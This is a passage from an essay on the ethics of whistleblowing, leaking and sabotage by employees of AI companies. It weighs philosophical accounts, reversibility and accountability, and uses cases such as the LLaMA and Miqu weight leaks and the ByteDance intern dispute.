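Delmas replies with an argument from the philosopher Kimberley Brownlee. Institutions have to write general rules, which do not anticipate every case, so the written duties of a post will sometimes conflict with the responsibilities that make the post worth having. For example, the engineer's contract requires her to keep test results confidential, but the company employs testers to keep dangerous models from reaching the public. Brownlee thinks the underlying responsibility should usually take priority. Delmas defends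 only the weaker claim that breaking the rule may sometimes be right, which is enough for her argument.

Delmas's idea of political vigilantism builds on two others. Ordinary vigilantes use or threaten violence against supposed criminals, and so take over the work of the police. The legal scholar Youngjae Lee extended the idea to traitors and spies, who interfere with the state's exclusive control of force. She thinks that someone who leaks evidence of government wrongdoing does neither, because the leaker challenges how the state uses its power without taking it over. The leak still breaches a duty to respect the way a legitimate state distributes power.

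The duty is strongest in a democracy and may be absent under a tyranny. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, the Chinese artist Ai Weiwei published a list of the children who had died, because the government had not recorded the casualties. Delmas also counts this as political vigilantism. But she assumes that the Chinese state seriously lacks legitimacy, and if it does, she sees no presumption against what he did.

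She gives three conditions for a justified leak in a democracy, and says they hold other things being equal and are not strictly necessary and sufficient.

The first condition is that the state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or a policy that the public ought to know about and debate, even if that policy is legal. Two federal judges disagreed about whether the surveillance Snowden exposed was lawful, but for Delmas it matters more that citizens had no chance to discuss it. She says the same about the count of deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan that Manning's documents contained. There was nothing wrong with keeping a count, but the White House had denied having one.

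The second is that the leaker should normally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think them useless. Manning reported the detention of fifteen Iraqis for printing critical literature, and a superior told her to drop it. Snowden did not go up the chain of command, but Delmas excuses him because of what had happened to earlier critics of the same agency. One such critic, Thomas Drake, had complained to his superiors, two inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress, and years later gave unclassified documents to a newspaper. The government charged him under the Espionage Act but dropped those charges just before trial, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

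Third, the leaker must take serious precautions against harm, by choosing recipients carefully and editing the material. Snowden gave his documents to experienced journalists rather than publishing them himself. Delmas contrasts him with the Bush administration officials who exposed Valerie Plame as a CIA operative to discredit her husband, a leak she considers plainly unjustifiable.

Critics object that Delmas's first condition lets each official decide what the public ought to know. She answers that past leakers mostly reacted to secrets that almost anyone would have found troubling, and that the risk from deluded leakers is close to nil if they meet the other two conditions. The second part of her answer is too optimistic. A careful person can try every lawful route, remove every name, and still be wrong about whether the programme was objectionable. These precautions limit the harm from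 such a mistake but don't help the leaker recognise it.

### A defence in court, but no right

Even if some leaks are justified, people may not have a right to leak. Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, argues that people have neither a legal nor a moral right to disclose state secrets to the public.

His case against a legal right has three steps. If a state may keep some secrets and forbid people to disclose them, a legal right to disclose them would be a right to break the law. Lawyers try to avoid this problem by placing leaks under freedom of expression, but they then ask whether the public's interest in the information outweighs the damage. The leaker's own right plays no part in that calculation, whereas a right normally lets people act without having to show that their actions are best for everyone. Finally, society wants to protect leakers because of what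 the public learns from them, not because leaking secrets is a basic interest everybody has.

A moral right to leak might survive these objections, since some philosophers believe people can have a moral right to do wrong. For example, a rich person who gives nothing to charity may be acting badly but within his rights. David Lefkowitz uses this idea to defend civil disobedience, even when the protesters' cause is mistaken. Boot thinks leaking is different because protesters who break a law leave it in force until other people agree to change it, while a single leaker can immediately undo a decision to keep something secret.

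The damage can also be much greater. During the Second World War, the US naval officer Morton Seligman leaked decoded Japanese messages to a journalist, and the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the navy had known details of Japan's battle plans. The Japanese apparently never realised that the Americans had broken their code, but if they had, they would almost certainly have replaced it. If people had a moral right to leak even when leaking is wrong, that right would have covered Seligman's leak.

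Boot prefers a justification defence, in which the defendant admits to breaking the law but argues that it was the right thing to do, as someone who hit an attacker might plead self-defence. Leaking remains a crime, so the risk of punishment still discourages frivolous and false disclosures. His conditions resemble Delmas's, but he ranks them. The defence fails unless the material reveals grave wrongdoing, or a major policy that officials carried out in secret and that reasonable people might have opposed. If the material meets that condition, a court asks whether the leaker tried more discreet channels and removed anything harmful that the accusation did not need. A leaker who fails one of these later tests could still receive a lighter sentence.

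The ranking is useful for AI companies. An engineer might spend a year raising the alarm, take every precaution, and then publish a model's weights. Since the weights don't show that anyone did wrong, she fails the first test, and her patience and precautions cannot make up for that.

Writers disagree about whether the leaker also needs a good motive. Boot does not require good faith, but Kumar and Santoro require the right kind of intent. Under their "harm test", the person should expect to risk more than she stands to gain. The test gives odd results where the law offers rewards for information. Bradley Birkenfeld, a wealth manager who reported his Swiss bank to the US authorities, received an award of $104 million. He might fail the test if he expected anything like that sum, but that would not make his evidence less useful to the tax authorities. Kumar and Santoro admit that their test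 looks redundant when a selfish disclosure brings criminals to justice, which favours Boot's position.

### From state secrets to company secrets

Delmas and Boot both limit these arguments to governments, and their concern about democratic authority applies only weakly to a company, which chooses its own secrets. A leaker still defies a democratic decision, because elected legislatures passed the laws that protect trade secrets. But the legislatures decided only that companies may keep valuable information private, not that this particular test result should be.

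Boot's objection to a legal right is weaker for company secrets, for a similar reason. A legislature that forbids disclosing its own state's secrets can hardly also grant a right to disclose them, but it can easily decide that some company secrets do not deserve protection. The European Union has done this for certain public disclosures, so a worker who makes one of them needs no special defence.

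The argument that the public ought to debate a policy is also weaker when the policy is a company's rather than a government's. Citizens have a claim to know what their government does in their name, but they have no similar claim to know a company's prices or its next product, and public curiosity about those plans doesn't justify a leak. The claim is stronger when a company's decision exposes outsiders to serious danger without their consent. That could include the plan for a model that is harder to monitor, if the leaker can show that the danger is serious.

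In one respect, a company engineer has less excuse for leaking than a government official. An official who uncovers wrongdoing by the state may have to report it to another part of the same state, as Drake did. The engineer can go to a regulator independent of her employer, if one has authority over the problem. If none does, her position is closer to Snowden's.

### Sabotage and the argument from consequences

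Sabotage has to overcome more objections than leaking, and the fullest discussion of when it could be justified concerns the environment. In *The Morality of Ecosabotage*, Young (2001) asks whether any argument shows that destroying property for a cause is never justified. He starts from the philosopher Michael Martin's 1990 argument that some such acts could be justified in principle, though nobody had shown that any particular act was.

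One of the three objections Young considers is that sabotage erodes respect for the law and so damages society. He answers that nobody has shown that sabotage for the environment has this effect, and that even if it did, the benefits might outweigh the harm.

Another objection is about consistency. If an activist may destroy bulldozers for a cause she values highly, then an opponent of abortion may apparently bomb clinics, and a logger may disable the activist's vehicle. The most serious objection is that society could not survive if everyone who felt strongly enough about a cause behaved like this.

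To answer, the saboteur has to find a relevant difference between her act and the others. She might say that her beliefs are rational and theirs are not. Young sees a problem with this, because environmental saboteurs disagree with one another about whether nature matters for its own sake or for the sake of people. He prefers to look at consequences, and holds that some acts of sabotage can reasonably be expected to do more good than harm, though most cannot. Many people will misjudge this, and Young insists that a saboteur weigh the resulting damage against her own act, even though she is not responsible for what they do. He concludes that we should judge sabotage case by case.

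Young calls his approach constrained utilitarianism, and it relies on two assumptions that greatly help the saboteur. The first is that most people already approve of her goal, so she is not coercing the majority. A worker who wants to stop an AI model cannot take this for granted. The second is that the reasoning should include future generations and animals, and leave out preferences that rest on false beliefs or bad logic. Young assumes this because he doubts that ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would justify sabotage, given how many people prefer jobs and growth to conservation. It is reasonable to count future people, but risky to let the saboteur decide which preferences are irrational, since she already believes that the people who disagree with her are mistaken.

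### Sabotage as defence against a threat

Manson (2024), in *Eco-sabotage as Defensive Activism*, tries to avoid this by treating sabotage as a form of defence. Someone may break an attacker's weapon to protect himself or another person, even though breaking other people's property is normally wrong. Manson argues that some environmental sabotage is permissible for the same reason. He takes five conditions from the theory of just war:

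- **Just cause:** the act responds to a threat to something as important as a human right.
- **Reasonable chance of success:** it is likely enough to protect what is under threat.
- **Proportionality:** it does not do too much damage for what it protects. Breaking someone's leg to stop a pinch would be disproportionate.
- **Necessity:** no less harmful means would achieve the same result.
- **Discrimination:** it targets property and never people.

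He adds that the saboteur must be able to justify the act publicly by appealing to values that others in a democracy cannot reasonably reject, such as the right to life. A personal belief that animals have the same right to life as humans does not qualify, because many people reject it.

Manson tests the conditions on Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who damaged the Dakota Access oil pipeline in 2017. After trying hearings, petitions, boycotts and hunger strikes, they burned construction machinery and used torches on the pipeline. A campaign group estimated that they caused about $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months. Courts sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six. Manson thinks one can make a case for them, but not a straightforward one, because a temporary delay to one pipeline may not have protected anybody's rights.

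He prefers the example of the Valve Turners, five activists who in 2016 closed emergency valves on pipelines in four US states to stop oil coming from Canada. They warned the operators first and broke little except some chains. They also planned to argue in court that they had acted to prevent a greater harm. In Minnesota the defendants won permission to use this defence, but the judge acquitted them before they could present it.

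An employee who commits sabotage has more to justify than these activists did. Manson calls environmental sabotage pro tanto wrong on two counts, because it breaks the law and usually destroys property. An engineer who ruins her own company's model does both and also betrays the people who trusted her with access.

### Does a danger from AI resemble an attack?

A danger does not have to be certain before people may defend themselves or others. If someone points a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers at a stranger, a bystander may knock it away, although the stranger would probably survive a pull of the trigger. It matters more that the bystander can see who is creating the danger and who would suffer, that the danger is immediate, and that knocking the gun away removes it.

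The engineer's case shares only some of these features. The company is about to release a model that helps people attack hospitals, but a criminal would still have to choose to use it, and nobody knows which hospital he would pick. Manson accepts that defence may also be justified against acts that raise a risk, but thinks the justification is weaker and would need a high likelihood that someone's rights will be violated. If the engineer's tests show that ordinary users can easily get working help with an attack, she might come close to that standard.

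A more general fear fits the defensive conditions much less well. Suppose a colleague believes that the company's research has a two per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in ten years. Two per cent is not a high likelihood, and ten years leaves time for laws, public argument and further research. Someone who reasons purely from consequences can reply that a two per cent chance of global catastrophe is an enormous expected loss. But if that were enough to justify sabotage, almost any sabotage could be justified, because the saboteur can always imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh the damage.

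The sum also has to use the right number. What counts is the difference that the act makes:

expected benefit = (chance of disaster without the act − chance of disaster with it) × size of the disaster

Suppose the engineer thinks the release has a five per cent chance of leading to an attack that kills a hundred people, an expected loss of five lives. She wipes the model's files, but the company restores them from a backup and releases the same model a month later. The chance of an attack is still about five per cent, so she has barely reduced the expected loss. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, for example if the regulator gets time to examine the model. Her sabotage could even increase the risk if the company skips further tests to make up the lost month.

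Another difficulty is that Manson's requirement of public justification deals with disagreement about values, while people who argue about AI disagree mostly about how likely a disaster is and what would prevent it. Almost everyone agrees that mass death would be terrible. A worker who sabotages a model imposes her own estimate on colleagues who share her values and have seen the same evidence. The defensive account therefore works best when the danger is so well documented that informed people would accept it. But then an authority is also more likely to act if someone shows it the documents.

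### How good the evidence has to be

The evidence should be stronger where fewer people will check it before the act takes effect. A regulator can investigate first, so an engineer needs only reasonable grounds for her report. A newspaper can check documents and ask the company for comment, but it can't compel anyone to answer, so she needs records that largely prove her claim without further explanation. Nobody reviews sabotage beforehand, so she would need to become, on her own, about as sure as a careful investigator would be at the end of an inquiry.

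Workers rarely know all the facts that bear on a disclosure. The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects to leaks of national security material partly because leakers do not know why officials made a decision or what else a disclosure might affect. Kumar and Santoro reply that every choice under uncertainty has this problem, and that nobody could disclose anything if complete knowledge were necessary. They think that evidence of a crime or a gross violation of rights can be enough to outweigh the uncertainty.

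That seems right for an altered safety report, but Sagar's point still suggests that the engineer should first ask why the manager removed the finding, if she can do so without putting the evidence at risk. The manager may have removed it because a second team could not reproduce it, or because the company had already sent it to the regulator separately. A convincing answer would save her from making a false accusation, and her case would be stronger if the answer were evasive.

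A later investigation's findings are only partial evidence of whether the worker was right. Investigators call a report substantiated when they find enough evidence to support it. If they don't, the report may be false, records may be missing, or witnesses may have kept quiet. The share of reports that an employer substantiates is likewise only partial evidence of how often workers are right, because it also depends on how hard the employer looks.

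A substantiated report does not establish that the worker needed to leak to a newspaper, either. Confirmation that a manager cut the finding would show only that she was right about the filing.

### When lawful routes have run out

Nearly all these writers want a worker to try lawful routes first, and nearly all allow exceptions. Boot gives the clearest list of exceptions, under which a person may go straight to the public if she reasonably believes that other channels would be futile, that using them would lead someone to destroy evidence or retaliate, or that there is an imminent threat to life, health, safety or the environment.

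In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind applied similar reasoning to AI companies in an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They accepted that staff should use an adequate channel first once one existed. If it failed, they wanted companies not to retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks with the public.

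They do not specify who decides that a channel has failed. A worker whose warning changed nothing may believe nobody listened, while her superiors believe they listened and disagreed. Not every refusal should count as a failure, because a worker would then have exhausted the lawful routes whenever she lost an argument. A fairer test is whether a competent person without a strong interest in the answer looked at the evidence and gave reasons.

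On the reported facts, the OpenAI executives who set aside two employees' warning about monitoring did not meet that test. They cited the release schedule, which they had an interest in keeping. This addressed the delay that better monitoring would cause, but not the danger of doing without it. The two employees had good reason to take their warning further.

The employees did not yet have grounds to go to the press, let alone to interfere with the models. De George's conditions would still have required them to try the board. Members of Congress, who had some power to inquire, were also willing to listen, since they later took up the matter. The employees could have skipped these steps only if they had reason to think them useless, or if the danger was too close for them to wait.

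Necessity is hardest to establish for sabotage, because leaking is usually still possible when whistleblowing has failed. Manson would allow sabotage only after legal means and then civil disobedience have been exhausted, unless a threat leaves no time to try them. Even in such an emergency, an engineer who has time to wipe a model's files can usually call someone with the power to order the company to stop.

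## Whether the act can be undone

An engineer with good grounds for acting may still turn out to be wrong, and the harm then depends on how far other people can put right what she did. It helps to look separately at the act, its effects and the decisions it forces on others, because some may be reversible when others are not.

Suppose she wipes the model's release files on a Friday and the company restores them from a backup on Monday. The company has undone the act, but her colleagues have lost their weekend. Restoring the files also doesn't reverse the decisions others made in the meantime. A customer has signed a three-year contract with a rival because the launch slipped, and the company has decided that only managers may see safety tests from now on.

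People can sometimes repair the effects of an act they cannot take back. A newspaper cannot unpublish a story about the manager who cut the test result, but a prompt and prominent correction might repair most of the damage to his reputation.

### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more "option value". It can make waiting the better choice even when acting immediately looks better than doing nothing.

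Suppose the engineer could permanently destroy every copy of the model. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it is as dangerous as her tests suggest. Compared with leaving it alone, destroying it does 100 units of good if it is that dangerous and 100 units of harm if it isn't, because a useful product would be lost. A second team will finish repeating her tests in a week. Waiting for their results would reduce the benefit by 10 units, because a few customers will have early access in the meantime.

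| Choice | If the model is dangerous (60%) | If it is not (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy it now | +100 | −100 | +20 |
| Wait a week, then destroy it only if the second team confirms the danger | +90 | 0 | +54 |
| Have a regulator halt the release now, and lift the halt if the second team finds no danger | +100 | −10 | +56 |

Given what she knows today, destroying the model is better than leaving it alone. Waiting is better still, because she avoids the whole loss if the second team finds no danger. The option value is 34 units, the difference between waiting and destroying the model now.

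A halt that the regulator can lift does slightly better than waiting, because it prevents all the harm if the model is dangerous and causes only a week's delay if the halt is a mistake. Weak evidence is therefore a much better reason to put off an irreversible act than to put off a reversible one.

These figures assume that the second team is always right. If it were wrong one time in five, waiting would still be worth about 35 units. With a team that is always right, destroying the model at once would be better than waiting only if the week's delay lost more than two thirds of the benefit.

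Waiting has option value only if new evidence could change the decision and somebody can still act when it arrives. If nobody will repeat the tests, the engineer gains nothing by putting off her decision for a week. The calculation also leaves out whether the decision is hers to make. A second result that confirmed the danger would give her a stronger case to take to the regulator, and so less reason to destroy anything herself.

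### Mistaken reports and leaked documents

If the engineer reports the altered filing and the regulator finds that the company had sent the missing result separately, the regulator can close the case. She asked it only to investigate, so nobody has to reverse a decision about the model.

The manager may still spend months under suspicion, and colleagues who heard about the accusation may never hear that the regulator cleared him. The engineer can reduce this harm by reporting what the two documents contain and leaving out her guesses about his motives. The regulator can reduce it by keeping the inquiry confidential until it has found evidence of wrongdoing.

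Nobody can make a leaked document secret again. If a newspaper uses it to claim wrongly that a manager hid a danger, the newspaper can correct the claim, although fewer people may read the correction than read the story. But if the document also describes a cheaper way to train models, rivals will still know the method after the correction. Some secrets matter less with time. A launch date is of little use to a competitor after the launch, but a junior employee's name may stay attached to the scandal for years.

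Someone who discloses documents can release more later but cannot take any back, which is another reason to leave out material that the accusation does not need.

### Why nobody can recall copied weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, fix a fault or cut off a customer, but it has no such control over copies of the weights on other people's computers. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy report on models whose developers publish the weights, says such models come with "no undo button". The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to use it, and anyone who wants the fault will keep the old one.

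Someone who releases a model's weights also makes that decision for everyone else, including the company's security staff, its board and any regulator that wanted to restrict access. Once a model is public, guarding particular copies no longer has any value, as RAND (2024), a US research organisation, observes in its study of how to secure model weights.

Destroying a model can be easier to reverse than publishing its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both older models. A company that lost every copy of a model like these could train a replacement if it was willing to pay that much again and wait. It could not retrieve weights that thousands of strangers had copied, however much it spent. So on reversibility alone, publishing a dangerous model can be worse than destroying it.

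One reply is that better models soon overtake any leaked one. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, said in an interview that the strength of this reply depends on the concern (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Newer models matter if the concern is which country leads in AI, although a thief might still gain years. They matter much less if the concern is that someone will use the stolen model to do something terrible, because the old model could still be used for that.

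Another reply is that somebody would soon have published an equally capable model anyway. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models with public weights trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The Centre also points out that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. If that is going to happen, a leak only brings the danger forward, but hospitals still permanently lose months they could have used to repair their networks.

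### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

By RAND's count in 2024, a leading model had been "irreversibly leaked" at least once and perhaps twice. Neither was a public-interest leak.

The clearer case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in early 2023. Its weights were online within weeks. As Nevo understood it, one person who already had them published them. Many people outside the company had access, because Meta was giving the weights to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", as Nevo put it. Meta planned to make the model public anyway, but it lost control over when that happened and who got the model.

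The other case came in January 2024, when someone anonymously uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Miqu came from Mistral, a French company that published its smaller models and charged for access to its larger ones. It was more capable than Mistral's public models, though not the company's best. Mistral's chief executive blamed an "overenthusiastic employee" of a client and said the company had distributed the model quite openly to its clients. He responded publicly by suggesting, half in jest, that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

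In both cases, the person responsible had apparently received a copy from the developer, directly or through a client. A company that hands out copies freely relies on the discretion of people it may hardly know.

Nevo listed only these two cases in the interview, published in August 2024. The insider cases at Google and OpenAI that reached the courts in 2026 concerned documents and recordings.

Neither leak led to a known disaster, so an irreversible act can have mild consequences. But Nevo did not think the leaks were the kind of event his study was about, since neither company had treated its model as critical to protect. The leaked models were also much weaker than the ones companies now guard most closely, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if one of those leaked. The Centre for Future Generations similarly argues that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence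 that the models developers publish on purpose are safe.

### Sabotage that lasted minutes, and sabotage that cost far more

On 2 November 2017 Donald Trump's Twitter account disappeared, and Twitter restored it 11 minutes later. According to Fortune's *A Twitter Employee ‘Inadvertently Deactivated’ Trump’s Account on Last Day at Work* (2017), the company first blamed human error and then said that a customer-support employee had deactivated the account on their last day.

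The person was Bahtiyar Duysak, a German contractor. According to Duysak, as relayed by Engadget (2017), he received an alert near the end of his final shift that someone had reported Trump's account. He started deactivating it but did not expect the deactivation to go through. He called this a mistake, and in DW's *German behind short-lived closure of @realDonaldTrump* (2017) he said "it was just random". If he is right, it is doubtful that this was sabotage, because he did not mean to disrupt anything.

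Whatever he intended, Twitter could easily undo it, because anyone could see that the account had gone and the company could switch it back on. The effects were slight, although losing the account for 11 minutes might have mattered in a crisis. The most lasting consequence was probably Twitter's decision to add safeguards against a repeat.

The damage at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, is much harder to measure. In October 2024 ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern who had maliciously interfered with the training of an AI model that summer. Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the interference had affected more than 8,000 of the specialised chips used in training and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance replied that these claims were exaggerated and that its online operations and other commercial projects had not been affected (TechNode, 2024). But the headline of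 Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million.

The next month ByteDance sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the company accused him of tampering with code and also wanted a public apology. Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing at the time.

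The court found that Tian had broken his contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for. He also lost all his wages from the company. These details come from IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report from October 2026, which gives no date for the ruling. By then Tian was running his own AI company, and he admitted he had acted wrongly. He said he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and also called what he did retaliation.

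None of these sums reliably measures the damage. ByteDance had reason to understate the harm when reassuring the public and to overstate it when claiming compensation. The court's award may also differ from the actual loss. If the interference stopped a training run, ByteDance could repeat the run, but would have to pay for the computing time twice.

Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports a more destructive case. In September 2024, a Beijing engineer named Wang deleted 89 terabytes of files belonging to his company's AI games department, including training material collected over several years. Training stopped, and the company spent heavily on staff and computing to recover the data and start again. Wang said he had thought the files were no longer needed. Prosecutors concluded that he wanted room on the company's machines to run a model for an outsider. The court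 sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan, and he lost his appeal.

Neither Tian nor Wang claimed to be stopping a serious wrong, so their cases do not help settle whether sabotage can be justified. They show how much the damage from sabotage can vary. A saboteur may also be unable to predict that damage. An engineer who means only to delay a release might delete files, assuming that the company has a good backup, and then learn that she deleted the last copy.

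The damage also depends on how soon somebody notices. The system erased files for 17 hours before Wang's colleagues discovered the deletion and stopped it. If the engineer secretly trained a model badly while reporting that all was well, nobody might notice for months. Other teams would use her false results to choose their next experiments, and later have to work out which of their own conclusions were wrong. Quiet sabotage that destroys no files can therefore be harder to undo than an obvious deletion.

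### When doing nothing is irreversible too

Waiting can also do permanent harm. A patient could die if criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers. If the company itself publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall them. The Centre for Future Generations warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm from such models "could be a costly mistake".

That warning is a good reason not to assume that inaction is the safe choice. In the numerical example, suppose the release is tomorrow and nobody can prevent the harm after that. Waiting a week is then worth nothing, so destroying the model now is better by 20 units. But the regulator's temporary halt is still worth 56 units. Urgency is a reason to act soon, and it favours an irreversible act only when no reversible one would work in time. The Centre was addressing governments and developers, who can impose a precaution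 and lift it later.

Sometimes there may be no reversible act. Suppose the release is tonight, the board has refused to stop it and the regulator does not answer. The engineer then faces possible permanent harm whatever she chooses. She has to compare how likely and how serious each harm is, and she may judge both badly. Even then, delaying the release is easier to defend than destroying the model, because a delay gives other people time to correct her.

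Doing nothing tonight also leaves others free to act. A colleague may still object, and the regulator may still order the company to withdraw the model from its servers tomorrow. If she publishes the weights, she takes that choice away from all of them, which is one reason the unilateralist's curse is worse for irreversible acts. Publishing them would also give criminals the model she wants to keep from them.

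The argument from irreversible inaction fits a weights leak better when the worker fears that her company will gain lasting power by keeping a model to itself. She might say that by the time everyone agrees the company is too powerful, it will be too late to act. That could be true, but such power normally takes time to build, and courts, legislatures and competitors can resist it as it grows. She could also wait a month and, if she still has access, release the weights then with more evidence.

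The company might cut off her access before then, so she may feel that she has to act now. Losing access would end her chance to release the weights, but other people could still act against the company, and she could still tell a regulator what she had seen.

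## Whether the act is open and someone answers for it

Other people can correct a mistaken act only if they know that somebody did it, and to judge it fairly they also need to know why. An engineer may have excellent reasons and still act in a way that nobody else can examine.

Publicity means that an act and the reasons for it are open, while accountability requires an identifiable person to answer for the act. The engineer who found the altered safety filing could act with both, only one, or neither.

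| What she does | Publicity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the filing to a newspaper under her own name | High: anyone can read the evidence and her reasons | High: her employer and the courts know whom to question |
| Reports to the regulator in confidence | Low: the public learns nothing for now | High: the regulator knows who she is and can question her |
| Leaks the filing anonymously | Partial: people can read the documents but cannot question the person who chose them | Low: nobody knows who is responsible |
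| Secretly spoils the model's training | None | None |

A confidential report need not be anonymous, though it can look furtive because the engineer may tell neither her manager nor the public about it. The regulator knows her name, can ask how she got the documents and what she left out, and may be able to take action against her if she lied. The regulator must in turn answer to courts and legislators for what it does with her report. Confidentiality also protects the manager if he proves innocent. Private communication, including the Signal messages in the OpenAI dismissals, is therefore poor evidence that someone is avoiding responsibility.

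If she reports to the regulator anonymously, the regulator can still check the documents but may not be able to ask her about them. This makes her report less useful, but it does little injustice to anyone, because the regulator investigates before acting against the company.

### Rawls on breaking the law in public

The best-known argument for openness comes from the theory of civil disobedience, which means breaking the law on principle to change a law or policy. In *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, the political philosopher John Rawls requires protesters to act openly and give fair notice. He compares their protest to public speech. They are trying to persuade the majority that it has violated its own principles of justice, which they can't do if the majority doesn't know they have acted.

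Protesters must also be willing to accept the legal consequences. Rawls thinks it is hard to convince others, or even to be sure oneself, that one is acting from conscience. A person who acts openly and without violence gives what he calls a "bond of one's sincerity", like money he would lose if he broke his word.

A worker's sincerity matters because she chooses which documents to disclose, even though her motive does not decide whether she is a whistleblower. Readers can check that a memo is genuine, but they cannot see a second memo that explains it if she left that one out. They have to rely partly on her honesty, and they have more reason to do so if she has disclosed the documents under her own name and risked her career. Even then, they know only that she believes what she is saying, since a fanatic might accept the same penalty and be completely wrong.

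Rawls limited his theory of civil disobedience to citizens who break the law in a nearly just democracy. He accepted that militants who reject a deeply unjust system may try to escape punishment, and that such resistance is sometimes justified. He also preferred to reserve civil disobedience for clear injustices, such as denying a minority the vote. He thought most disputes about economic policy belong in ordinary politics, because they depend on speculative beliefs and extensive statistical information. In such disputes it is hard to rule out self-interest and prejudice, or to convince others of one's good faith.

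Forecasts of disaster from AI raise similar difficulties. Most people would quickly understand why an engineer exposed a doctored safety report. But if a worker discloses secrets because she puts the chance of a catastrophe at ten per cent, while her colleagues put it at one per cent, the public may still be unable to tell who is right after she publishes all her reasons.

### Which kinds of openness matter

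Philosophers use "publicity" for several different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* distinguishes five:

- doing the act in the open;
- not hiding one's identity;
- warning the authorities beforehand;
- taking responsibility for the act;
- justifying it by principles of justice that the public shares.

Advance warning is the easiest of these to give up. If activists announced they were about to trespass on a military base, guards would stop them. An engineer who told her employer she was about to visit a newspaper would probably lose her access within the hour.

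According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some theorists count a secret act as civil disobedience as long as the person takes responsibility for it afterwards. On their view, Edward Snowden committed civil disobedience because, although he took the documents secretly, he later identified himself and defended what he had done. Other theorists call covert acts "uncivil" and leave open whether they are justified.

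Santoro and Kumar (2018), in *Charting Dissent*, place whistleblowing outside civil disobedience and treat it as its own form of civil dissent. They also discuss an example from Sissela Bok that comes close to combining the two, in which former CIA agents openly broke their oath of secrecy by publishing books about practices they considered unlawful and dangerous. However this is classified, readers knew who was making the accusations and could ask what the agents had to gain.

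### Kant's publicity test

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the rule the person is acting on, is incompatible with publicity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), the test applies to the maxim and not to the act, so it leaves some room for secret acts. A maxim can also pass the test and still be unjust.

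The entry gives the example of police who plan to raid a local mafia. They cannot announce the date, because the criminals would hide, but they could publish a general rule that they sometimes raid suspected criminals without warning.

The engineer's confidential report also passes the test. Reporting false safety filings to regulators in confidence would still work if every company knew that workers did it. It might even work better, since managers would be less tempted to falsify anything.

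A saboteur might follow the rule of secretly spoiling her employer's work whenever she judges it too dangerous. If employers knew that their staff followed this rule, they would check everyone's work and trust nobody alone with an important system, which would defeat the rule's purpose. Some of the rules Kant himself discusses fail for the same reason. He argues that a large state cannot announce that it intends to absorb a small neighbour because the small states would unite against it.

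However, whether a rule defeats itself when made public depends partly on who has power, so this is an unreliable test for injustice. A company with no serious competitors might announce that it ignores safety complaints and lose nothing. Workers who secretly obstructed a tyrant's weapons programme would fail the test merely because the tyrant could stop them if he knew.

On another reading of Kant's principle, the test is whether a rational public could accept the rule. People could accept unannounced police raids if a court can examine each one afterwards. They would find it much harder to accept a rule that lets any engineer spoil a project on her own judgment and never tell anyone, because nobody would catch the engineers who were wrong.

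The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought it could be right to do something in secret that would be wrong to do openly. For example, a public exception to the rule against lying would make people more willing to lie, while a secret one would not. A saboteur could argue similarly that her one careful act does good, but that publicity would encourage careless imitators. Sidgwick even thought that people should keep this doctrine fairly quiet. His reasoning is consistent, but anyone who overrates her own judgment can use it, and a person who follows it hides her act from anyone who might correct her.

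### The case against demanding openness

A worker who names herself can lose her career or her freedom. According to Delmas, the FBI harassed Thomas Drake and three other critics of the National Security Agency, even though they had used lawful internal channels. The American laws that protected other federal employees did not cover intelligence workers. Someone who had watched this happen would have had good reason to hide her name.

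Punishment may also be a poor measure of what someone did. In an essay discussed in Truthdig's *Edward Snowden Explains What Makes Whistleblowing Permissible*, Snowden argues that control explains which leaks officials tolerate. He mentions David Petraeus, a former CIA director whom prosecutors barely charged for mishandling classified information. Chelsea Manning, a low-ranking analyst, received a 35-year sentence. The comparison is imperfect, because Petraeus gave notebooks to his biographer while Manning gave hundreds of thousands of documents to a website. But it is a reason not to assume that a long sentence is fair punishment for a disclosure.

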